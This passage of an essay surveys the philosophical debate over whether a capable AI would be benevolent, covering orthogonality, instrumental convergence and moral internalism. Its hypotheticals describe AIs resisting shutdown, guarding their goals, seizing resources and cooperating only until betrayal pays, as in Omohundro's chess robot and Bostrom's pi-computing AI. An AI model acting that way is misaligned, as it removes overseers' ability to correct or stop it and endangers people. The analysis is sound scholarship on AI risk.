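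This answers less of the objection than it might appear to. The villain's defect doesn't make his schemes fail, and Leitl and Zero Powers were worried about such schemes succeeding. Aristotle's claim also doesn't support the hope that capability will produce benevolence. He says that a person needs virtue in order to become practically wise, not that becoming cleverer makes a person virtuous. Applied to a seed AI, this would mean that the good ends have to come from something other than the AI's cleverness, as Yudkowsky also thought.

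Chapter 13 supports Yudkowsky more, because Aristotle argues there that virtue also needs practical wisdom. Children and animals may be brave or just by nature, but without reason these dispositions are "evidently hurtful", as a strong body that moves without sight may stumble badly (1144b8–12). This is the reliability claim, that a well-meaning agent with poor judgement does harm and better judgement would prevent some of it.

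The best-known statement of the objection comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant opens Section I by saying that only a good will is good without limitation (4:393 in the standard German edition). Understanding, wit, judgement, courage and persistence are good in some respects, he says, but they can become "extremely evil and harmful" if the will that uses them is not good. He applies this even to self-control and calm reflection, which can seem to be part of a person's inner worth. A villain's cold-bloodedness makes him "far more dangerous", and also more abominable, than he would be without it (4:394). Kant agrees with Yudkowsky that such qualities can also help a good will, and says that some of them make its work much easier.

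In section II Kant gives an example very close to that of the two doctors. He writes that a physician's instructions for making a patient healthy and a poisoner's for killing him with certainty are "of equal worth" in so far as each achieves its aim perfectly (4:415). He then remarks that parents don't know which ends their children will have, so they have them learn many skills useful for all sorts of ends, and commonly neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth having. Kant assumes here that some means are worth acquiring whatever one later wants, and the modern form of the objection relies heavily on the same assumption.

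### From what an AI could do to what it would do

Yudkowsky accepted that power and good will are different things, and on 24 January 2001 he used the word "orthogonal", by which philosophers now know the idea. Another member of the Extropians list had argued that an AI people could control would be nearly useless, fit for sorting trash or driving a car, and that a useful AI would be uncontrollable. Yudkowsky replied that "uncontrollable" is "semantically, orthogonal" to "friendly". Orthogonal lines are at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't limit its position along the other. His examples were Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who were altruistic but neither docile nor controllable.

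This claim was about control, not intelligence, and only about what the words mean. In the same message, Yudkowsky said that someone could still argue that a smart AI must in fact be both uncontrollable and unfriendly.

Yudkowsky later called the mistake of treating a possibility as a forecast the giant cheesecake fallacy. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a futurist who reasons that the size of cheesecake a mind can bake depends on its intelligence, that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. The futurist leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. It is just as easy to commit the fallacy when predicting disaster. LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* includes the example of arguing that a powerful enough AI could wipe out humanity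 while tacitly assuming that it would decide to. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky used the point against people who said that no friendly AI could last because it could always rewrite its own code. He wrote that he could swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, but he wouldn't, because he doesn't want people to die.

Zero Powers's example has the same gap if read as a prediction. An enemy that learns quickly is more dangerous, but that is no reason to expect an enemy. To predict harm from the objection, someone had to find a motive that many different agents would share.

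### Different goals, the same means

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, proposed several "drives", meaning tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have unless its makers explicitly counteract them. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript of a ten-minute version he gave in Memphis in March 2008. The main example in the talk is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

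The chess robot picks whatever action is most likely to serve its goal. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it acts to stop them. Better algorithms would help it in every later game, so it tries to improve itself. If its goal changed, it would stop pursuing chess, so it guards the goal. More space, time, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro said that without very careful design it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

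The example works only if the robot's goal includes games it has not yet started and the robot can predict how its own survival or an extra computer would affect them. A goal limited to finding the best move in the current position gives a program no reason to avoid being unplugged. Omohundro restricts his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, but a program could become extremely strong at finding the next move without acquiring a goal that includes later games.

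He also argued that self-improving systems would come to behave as though they were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever being better off. A system that could inspect its own design would have reason to remove such a weakness even before anyone exploited it. Bostrom later pointed out that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them, and that it may save effort by not correcting them. The strength of the pressure towards consistency therefore depends on the agent's surroundings.

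### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) is the standard statement of this objection, which it divides into two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples of possible goals for a superintelligence include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever.

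Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This is roughly what Aristotle called cleverness, so the thesis doesn't conflict with the claim that practical wisdom requires virtue. Some moral philosophers reject the thesis on other grounds. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects human beings.

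According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same means, because those means improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming better at thinking, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Under better thinking, he cites the standard result that the value of information is never negative in formal models. This is Good's theorem again, and he gives similar warnings about its assumptions. He objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

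Even a modest goal can have this effect. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get more resources and has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop. The reasoning is weaker if the agent must give something up to get resources, or if rivals have already taken them, and Bostrom says that nobody yet fully understands how competition between superintelligences would change it. Some agents also do better with less intelligence. For example, the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after it swims to a rock and settles there.

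Together, the two theses mean that the example of the indifferent AI in the hospital applies much more widely. An AI whose goal is to compute decimals of pi might cooperate with people for years because cooperation helps it compute more. Bostrom writes that if it ever found it could compute more by destroying people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Yudkowsky makes the point more briefly by saying that an AI that makes paperclips doesn't have to hate you, because you are made of atoms it can use. He asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of the two theses he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of Yudkowsky's statement of orthogonality too full of jargon to be sure about.

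### A proof for a simple world

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument about indifferent agents into a mathematical model. In the model, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's state. The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. Actions can use up or produce resources, and resources gained in one region make further actions possible in the others. Gaining a resource never removes any of the agent's options.

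They prove that if taking resources from a region pays for itself, and if those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal plan takes something from that region. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region a little. Let *u* be the best result it can get elsewhere without outside help, *U* the result it can get elsewhere with the extra resources, and *Δ* the most that the state of the region can matter to it. It will still take resources from the region whenever

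$$U > u + \Delta.$$

Their example is a world made of bits. Each cell in a region holds a 0, a 1 or an X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about one region of three cells, all 0, and people live in another region of three cells. Using only its own region, it can burn one cell to change another and end up with a single 1. If it burns all three of the people's cells instead, it can end up with three 1s. Even if it also valued leaving the people's region untouched, it would still burn those cells if it valued the two additional 1s more.

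The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and the model is idealised. The agent always finds the best plan, it stands outside the world it acts on, and regions affect one another only through resources. The inequality still applies to real agents. An agent with only a slight concern for people will put something else first if it stands to gain enough, and more capability tends to increase the potential gain. An agent would leave people's resources alone if taking them used up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this unlikely for the Earth, where an average square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

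### How far the objection reaches

The objection defeats the simplest argument for the disposition claim. Agents with nearly any goal have reason to become good at achieving it, so an agent's capability alone is no evidence about whether its goals are good.

In practice people usually know more than that, including something about where the agent came from. Height and weight are also separate axes on a graph. There are tall, light people and short, heavy ones, but a person's height is still evidence of their weight. Whether capability is evidence of benevolence depends on the last term of this equation:

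$$\frac{P(\text{benevolent}\mid\text{capable})}{P(\text{not benevolent}\mid\text{capable})}=\frac{P(\text{benevolent})}{P(\text{not benevolent})}\times\frac{P(\text{capable}\mid\text{benevolent})}{P(\text{capable}\mid\text{not benevolent})}$$

According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of capability can be combined with any goal. The thesis doesn't imply that benevolent and malicious agents are equally likely to become capable. Their relative likelihood depends on how agents come to exist.

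Suppose a medical school admits 90 students who care about patients and 10 who don't. If all of them become skilled surgeons, 90 per cent of the skilled surgeons care, so skill is no evidence of whether a student cares. If the teachers notice and expel half of the uncaring students before they learn to operate, 90 of the 95 surgeons care, or about 95 per cent. If the course is instead so brutal that half of the caring students leave and all the others stay, 45 of the 55 surgeons care, or about 82 per cent. A scalpel is equally useful to both kinds of student in all three cases, but the proportion who care differs because different students finish the course.

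AI developers also select which systems to train further, release or abandon, and they have commercial reasons to want models that are both capable and well behaved. But they could end up favouring systems that only appear well behaved. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a superintelligence that valued only the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare. He may have been right, but this is an engineering judgement that neither of his theses implies, and only evidence about the systems people build can test it.

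Bostrom also left room for the answer Yudkowsky had given in 2000. Before discussing convergent means, he lists another way to predict what a superintelligence will do. If we know what goal its designers intended and suppose they succeeded in giving it that goal, we can predict that it will pursue it. He writes that a more intelligent agent will then be more resourceful in doing so.

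## The view that intelligence itself leads to benevolence

J. R. Molloy expected artificial minds to be friendly "because it's the intelligent way to go", but he gave no argument for this. Yudkowsky had given one on the same list in 1998, two years before he told Jon Reeves that friendliness had to come from programmers. At the time, he thought that an agent that was intelligent enough would discover what was good and pursue it, whatever goal its makers had given it. If he was right, the disposition claim is true and the orthogonality thesis is false, because no extremely intelligent mind could be devoted to a goal like counting grains of sand.

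The argument has three premises. The first, which philosophers call moral realism, is that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will discover these truths. The third, a form of moral internalism, is that an agent that has discovered them will be moved to act on them. Suppose the hostile doctor takes up moral philosophy. If the premises are true and she is intelligent enough, she will discover moral truths, such as that poisoning patients is wrong, and will be moved not to poison them.

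The mathematician Olle Häggström examined the argument in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he named the three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He points out how kind the world would be if they were all true, since the laws of nature would allow matter to form minds and also guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent mind pushed the world towards the good. Häggström is sceptical, mainly about realism, but he doesn't rule it out.

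### The exchange of December 1998

Yudkowsky wanted people to bring about the Singularity, the arrival of minds far beyond the human level. He assumed that nobody yet knew what the objective morality was. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, thought people already knew some of it. He wrote that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He argued that if it was also good for people now alive to survive the Singularity, then postponing the Singularity for a year would be right if the delay greatly improved their chances of surviving it.

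On 4 December Yudkowsky replied that he was at least 90 per cent sure that such torture was not right, and that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer, but that he did not know it was wrong. He was less worried about survival, arguing that the new minds would save people if that really was the moral thing to do, and that the reasoning would not bind them if it was mistaken. He acknowledged that morality might not bind them at all, which would be "a REAL problem", but the only way he could think of to find out was to try it, and if this test of internalism failed, everyone might die.

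Bostrom agreed that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to tell good from bad, but he rejected internalism. He thought that whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how altruistic it was. Some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He therefore thought that the builders of a superintelligence should give it strong moral drives, preferably tied to a moral system that valued human survival.

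Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" in a message of 6 December. He asked what would happen if the builders chose the wrong values, or two values that conflicted. An AI with a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to relieve their own boredom. As the AI grew, errors in its original values would either cancel out or build up with unpredictable results. He gave built-in values a 1 per cent chance of leading to paradise. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it their own.

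The next day Bostrom (1998) answered that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms, including how they intended to apply them in particular cases. It would therefore know that nobody had wanted endless boredom. The builders would still have to define a moral system and give the AI a strong desire to live by it. They could include safeguards, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had also said it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans. Bostrom replied that people should do it even if it was slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive".

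Yudkowsky was right to worry about badly chosen values, but that worry does not support internalism. Someone would have to program the AI to look for correct answers, and an AI that wanted only to know the moral truth could find it and do nothing about it. If the programmers added an instruction to act on whatever it found, they would be building in a moral drive, as Bostrom recommended. The remaining disagreement would be over whether that drive should aim for a particular moral system or for whichever one turns out to be right.

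They also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would have goals. In February 1999 Yudkowsky suggested that it probably wouldn't, since goals might be an inessential feature of human minds. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour is purposeful by definition. A military commander may feel no emotion, but he can't plan a battle without knowing what outcome he wants. This affects the argument about morality, because a newly discovered moral truth would have to displace or outweigh any goal the mind already had, such as making paperclips, while a mind with no goals would have nothing to displace.

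Bostrom kept his position in his academic paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people can, to the extent that reasoning and evidence can answer ethical questions. People could even ask it what they would think after reflecting for a very long time. But its designers would choose its original motives, and he thought that its top goal should be friendliness. He argued that an AI that started with this goal would not deliberately get rid of it, for the same reason that Yudkowsky later gave for refusing a pill that would make him enjoy murder. Bostrom thought that this argument might not apply to humans, who often have no clear top goal. The argument applies equally well to an AI whose top goal is to make paperclips, as he recognised in the paper.

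### What the moral truth might require

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had moved partway towards Bostrom's position. He now wanted programmers to suggest to the AI a friendly goal that only an objective morality would replace. In his message of 6 September, he added that the AI should not drop this goal just because it noticed that the goal had no ultimate justification, but only once it had a better alternative. The programmers would have admitted the lack of justification from the start.

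This improves on Yudkowsky's 1998 position, because the AI has something to fall back on if moral realism is false. But he still assumed that an objective morality would motivate any AI that found it, and he had no plan for an AI that found it and did not change its behavior.

Even if all three premises were proved, the moral truth might not favour humans. Replying to Yudkowsky on 9 September, Zero Powers suggested that no single morality suits every intelligent being, but that each being has one that works best for it. An AI would then ask what was best for its own kind of being, and Zero Powers doubted that the answer would be to obey humans.

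A morality that was the same for everyone could be worse for people. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the moral truth is that agents should produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement holds the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would use them as raw material. This AI would be benevolent but not Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested converting almost everything but leaving the Milky Way for people.

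### Yudkowsky's retractions

Yudkowsky eventually gave up the argument altogether. In December 2004, in a message to the SL4 mailing list about raising money for AI, he wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs". He blamed the mistake partly on his parents and other people, who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality, benevolence or emotional maturity. He still thought they were wrong about humans, but he said that arguing against them so often had set him up to make the mistake about AIs.

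His 2008 essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reproduced on the website Read the Sequences, reconstructs an argument from 1997 that creating a superintelligence must be the right thing to do. The argument starts from the possibility that life has no meaning, in which case every outcome is equally good. That possibility can't favour one choice over another, so people should act as though life has a meaning. They don't know what that meaning is and probably can't work it out, so they need a superintelligence to do it. Anyone who objects that it might wipe out humanity is claiming either that this would be right, which they have no reason to think, or that nothing is right, in which case they have no grounds to object.

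The part about meaninglessness is valid. Let *p* be the probability that nothing matters, *c* the value that every outcome then has, and *V(a)* the expected value of an action *a* if something does matter. The action's overall expected value is

$$p\,c+(1-p)\,V(a).$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Yudkowsky had set *c* to 0, and he remarks in the essay that 100 would have worked just as well. He had been thinking of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, when it is only a way of ranking them.

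The argument fails because it leaves out the possibility that something matters, killing everyone is wrong, and the superintelligence does it anyway. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that nothing matters, a 40 per cent chance that something matters and the superintelligence acts on it, and a 10 per cent chance that something matters and the superintelligence ignores it. If building it is worth 100 in the second case and −1,000 in the third, and not building it is worth 0, then building has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −60. If the chance that nothing matters rises to 90 per cent and the other two fall in proportion, the expected value is −12, so building is still the wrong choice. The case in which nothing matters does cancel out, but the decision depends on how likely the superintelligence is to ignore what matters rather than act on it.

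Yudkowsky left out the third case because he took internalism for granted. He thought of "should" as nothing but a power to compel, so any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He also assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel every possible mind was what people mean by "right".

The argument has another fault, which the essay does not dwell on. Even if nothing matters objectively, people still prefer to stay alive, and they can object to a machine that would kill them for that reason alone. Bostrom had made this point in 1998. Häggström doubts that there are objective moral truths, but he says that he argues about ethics almost every day.

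In 1997 Yudkowsky considered the standard objection that no "ought" follows from pure logic, because an "ought" can only come from another "ought". He replied that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since a cause can only come from another cause. This shows at most that the objection may be flawed. It doesn't supply a first "ought", or any reason to think that a superintelligence would obey one.

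### Hall and Petersen

Later defenders of a link between intelligence and benevolence have mostly relied on less demanding premises. Hall argues from history in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Human genes have barely changed in forty thousand years, but in that time people have gone from small tribes in almost constant war to societies that live more or less peacefully across a continent. Hall thinks that better ideas explain this, and that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter. He sees ethics, like science, as a store of wisdom that many people built up over many generations. AIs could absorb all of it, and they could also be free of some human failings, such as the deference to authority that leads people to do cruel things on command.

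Hall supports this with two kinds of evidence. The first is that criminality falls as IQ rises. But he also says that almost all career criminals are poor, so the correlation may partly reflect poverty, and cleverer criminals may be harder to catch. The second is World Bank estimates of national wealth, which put wealth per person at about $439,000 in high-income countries and $7,500 in low-income ones. Natural resources make up 2 per cent of the total in the rich countries and 26 per cent in the poor ones. Most of the rest in the rich countries consists of people's skills and of institutions such as the rule of law. Hall concludes that honesty is advantageous in the long run and that smarter agents are more likely to see this.

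These figures may well show that trustworthy institutions make countries rich, but an agent that is honest because it benefits from honesty has no reason to stay honest when the benefit stops, and it need not care about anyone. Hall sees part of this problem. Under the heading "The Bad News", he warns that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, which could remove the pressure to return favours. The traits he expects an AI to keep however much it rewrites itself include intelligence, a knowledge of economics, the ability to give trustworthy guarantees, and self-interest, but not concern for others. Hall wants builders to give AIs a conscience, and calls an AI without one "a superhuman psychopath", so his view is closer to Bostrom's than its optimism suggests.

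Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from a point Bostrom accepts, that most goals are too complicated to program in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world where nobody has any paper left to clip. A superintelligence would therefore have to learn what its final goal is, which Petersen thinks is much the same as reasoning about it.

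It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed to meet some standard, and that standard seems to have been the agent's real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen replies that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the agent's aims, plans and beliefs fit together. Coherence is too formal to be a goal in itself, but it can favour one way of filling in a vague goal over another.

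He then argues that coherence leads to concern for others. He borrows the case of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday but minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel it that day, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent has to treat its future selves as allies. Software that can copy and split itself has no sharp line between a future self and a separate agent with the same goals. Petersen extends the argument back to the AI's designers, whose intentions it would consult to learn that they wanted useful paperclips. The designers' goals are in turn bound up with everyone else's. He says an AI that tried to make all those goals cohere would be reasoning ethically.

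The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the claim that an AI's goals must cohere with its designers' intentions as well as with each other. A woman who inherits a factory may understand why her grandfather founded it and still want to sell it. Her plans have to be consistent with each other, but not with his. An AI that already aimed to do what its designers meant would have a reason to study their intentions, but that aim would have come from the designers. Petersen also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to earlier arguments of this kind, that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want to maximise suffering.

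Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He considers each of his claims plausible but thinks it much less likely that all of them are true. Six independent claims that were each 82 per cent likely would have about the same 30 per cent chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to program directly. If an exact specification of a paperclip's alloy, shape and size were enough to get a superintelligence started, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

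### Reasoning about one's own goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When they say it would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities on a larger scale. When they say it could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept each statement in its own sense, but deny that the two together show a danger to humanity. People can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, so an agent with far more general intelligence should be able to do so too.

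Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program that plays Go. People who fear such a program assume it could have thoughts that go beyond the game, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why it could not then also think that some things are more important than winning, as an adult does when deciding to let a small child win at chess. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the thoughts that would make it dangerous but not the ones that might restrain it.

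Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that an agent can be able to change its goal without having any reason to. Like Omohundro's chess robot, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to protect that goal, because changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips. It might write excellent papers on ethics and understand that its goal is bad, yet have no motive to change it. The Go program acts on the thought of being turned off because that would affect whether it wins, but it would act on the thought that other things are more important only if it already cared about them.

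Häggström gives a similar answer but describes an exception. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems could capture the paperclip maker and offer it a choice. If the paperclip maker refuses to adopt the new goal, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker would agree to change its goal because that would result in more paperclips.

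He also doubts that the program would find the moral thoughts true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when neither affects the game, and a clever program would see that. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the program might agree that keeping the promise is better but not care.

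People do change their final goals, and Dung offers two possible explanations. People's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. Alternatively, goals and intelligence may be connected in humans but separate in AIs, because human and AI minds come about so differently. The first explanation is not very convincing, since people have starved themselves for a cause. The second is more plausible, but it means that human experience is poor evidence either for or against a connection between intelligence and goals in AIs.

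All these replies assume that a consideration can move an agent only if it serves something the agent already wants. Dung states this condition openly, and an internalist would reject it. Häggström admits that part of his own case is circular for this reason. He had said that a paperclip maker that switched to a worthier goal could never have been a true paperclip maker, but this presupposes that such stable goals are possible, and they may not be if the three premises of the moral argument are true.

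Dung therefore challenges internalism directly. In a 2020 survey, 65 per cent of specialists in the theory of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

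Dung then grants, for the sake of argument, the strongest version of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. The usual objection is the amoralist, who knows all about ethics and is unmoved by it. Strong internalists accept that people can talk and reason this way, but say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use "wrong" only to mean what others call wrong. A superintelligence could therefore say that killing is wrong and still kill everyone. Internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting".

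This makes it hard for all three premises to be true at once. If an agent can have moral knowledge without being moved by it, intelligence may be enough to acquire that knowledge, but internalism is false. If moral knowledge includes being moved, internalism is true by definition, but intelligence may not be enough. A defender needs some reason why getting better at predicting and planning should also change what an agent cares about.

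The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested, in an argument Dung discusses, that responding properly to evidence and responding properly to ethical considerations may develop together, so that a system could not easily lose the second ability without damaging the first. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. His claim is about what happens by default, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but if true it would make harmful superintelligences much less likely. Dung replies that Railton's argument concerns abilities and not goals. This reply is inadequate if responding properly to someone's pain includes wanting it to stop. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward at all to train an AI to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If only some rewards work, the training that produces broad ability would also limit the goals an AI could end up with.

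Häggström mentions a similar possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. An AI that repeatedly revises its goal might end up with one of a moderate number of final goals, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have to give it an initial goal close enough to a good final one. This possibility lies between the orthogonality thesis, which implies that the AI could end up with almost any goal, and the moral argument, which implies that it would always end up with the same one.

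Writers were still divided along these lines in 2026. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The same paper says that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them. An AI could then recognise its duty and not do it, so the argument depends largely on what "genuine" means. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip disaster "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, which classical decision theory takes for granted. That criticism is fair when applied to anyone who treats the separation as a discovery about real minds, but the disaster needs only one highly capable mind with a bad goal, which could exist even if intelligence and values usually influenced each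 other. The LessWrong post *Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a smaller claim. It accepts that the gap between "is" and "ought" is a strong argument about an agent's final goal, but finds it weak when applied to how the agent pursues that goal.

### The human evidence

Yudkowsky gave no evidence in 2004 for his view that intelligence and morality go together in people, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has offered some. Dung, in a summary of his own paper, reports Aaronson's remark that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. The physicist Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.

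Many of those who left were Jewish, however, and the regime began driving Jewish scholars out of the universities in 1933, so they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose it. Nor was Heisenberg the only physicist who stayed. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scientific blinders* (2019) describes the Uranium Club, a group of physicists who worked on a secret reactor for the Nazis. One of them, Walther Gerlach, told his colleagues that he had assured officials that a politician who possessed such an engine could achieve anything he wanted. Heisenberg and Paul Harteck had already worked out likely designs for a bomb. Measuring the effect of intelligence would require comparing physicists with other Germans who faced the same risks and temptations, and neither list of names provides that comparison.

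The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested something closer to internalism. If knowing what is right moves people to do it, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) review 18 measures, many of which don't rely on self-report, such as counts of abandoned cups and slammed doors at conferences. Voting records showed that ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments had all voted 1.1 times a year on average. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent over 3,000 e-mails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists answered 62 per cent, other philosophers 59 per cent and the remaining professors 58 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Among philosophy books that were off the shelf in libraries, 8.5 per cent of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue,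 compared with 5.7 per cent of the others.

Pooling 17 of the measures gave 8,477 observations of ethicists and 9,568 of other philosophers. Ethicists broke the relevant norm 20.8 per cent of the time and the others 21.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. Giving each measure equal weight also showed no difference. Schwitzgebel and Rust admit that the measures are a hodge-podge and that some of the norms are controversial.

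Their questions about meat are more revealing because they covered opinions as well as conduct. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports the full survey, which had replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments.

| Group | Rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
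| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it. This comparison is more informative than the figures for ethicists alone, which don't prove that any of them acted against their principles, since those who ate meat could all belong to the 40 per cent who saw nothing wrong with it. Reflection may still have changed what some ethicists did, because 27 per cent of them said they never ate mammals, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers and 14 per cent of other professors.

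Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, take these results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much influence on conduct. The results count against a strong form of internalism, on which moral knowledge reliably produces moral behaviour, though someone can have a moral motive and still do what is convenient. The studies are less informative about intelligence, since everyone in the survey was a professor, and they cover mostly small matters. Schwitzgebel and Rust say they have not examined whether ethicists are better at resisting false ideology, the subject of Aaronson's example.

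Aaronson has also argued that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice can't regard education and enlightenment as ways to make people morally better. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 LessWrong post by a moral realist, quotes this argument with approval. A reader replied that knowledge helps people achieve goals they already have, and that most people have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. Someone who doesn't want animals to suffer may give up meat after learning how farms treat them. Education can improve people in this way without giving them new final goals, but it would not have the same effect on an AI that started with no concern for anyone.

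## The view that curiosity would protect humanity

Since 2023 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok language models, has argued that a very curious AI would keep humanity alive because people are more interesting than empty planets. His argument requires only that the AI want to learn, not that it discover moral truths. Members of the Extropians list had discussed the same motive in September 2000, when Emlyn wrote a story about a superintelligence whose curiosity leads it to take over the Earth.

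### Curiosity as a means and as an end

In Yudkowsky's terms, curiosity can be a subgoal or a supergoal. The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* applies this distinction to xAI's plan and gives the example of a child who loves dinosaurs and wants to learn facts about them despite having no practical use for them.

Yudkowsky's claim that curiosity makes an AI more efficiently Friendly applies only to curiosity as a subgoal. Suppose a biopsy would teach a doctor something new about a disease but would not change how she treated her patient, and the pain counts as −1 for him. A doctor who cares only about her patient would skip the biopsy. A doctor who cares about him just as much but also values the discovery itself at 2 would do it. If she valued the discovery at 20, she would accept almost 20 units of harm to get it. A doctor who cared only about discoveries would ignore the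 harm.

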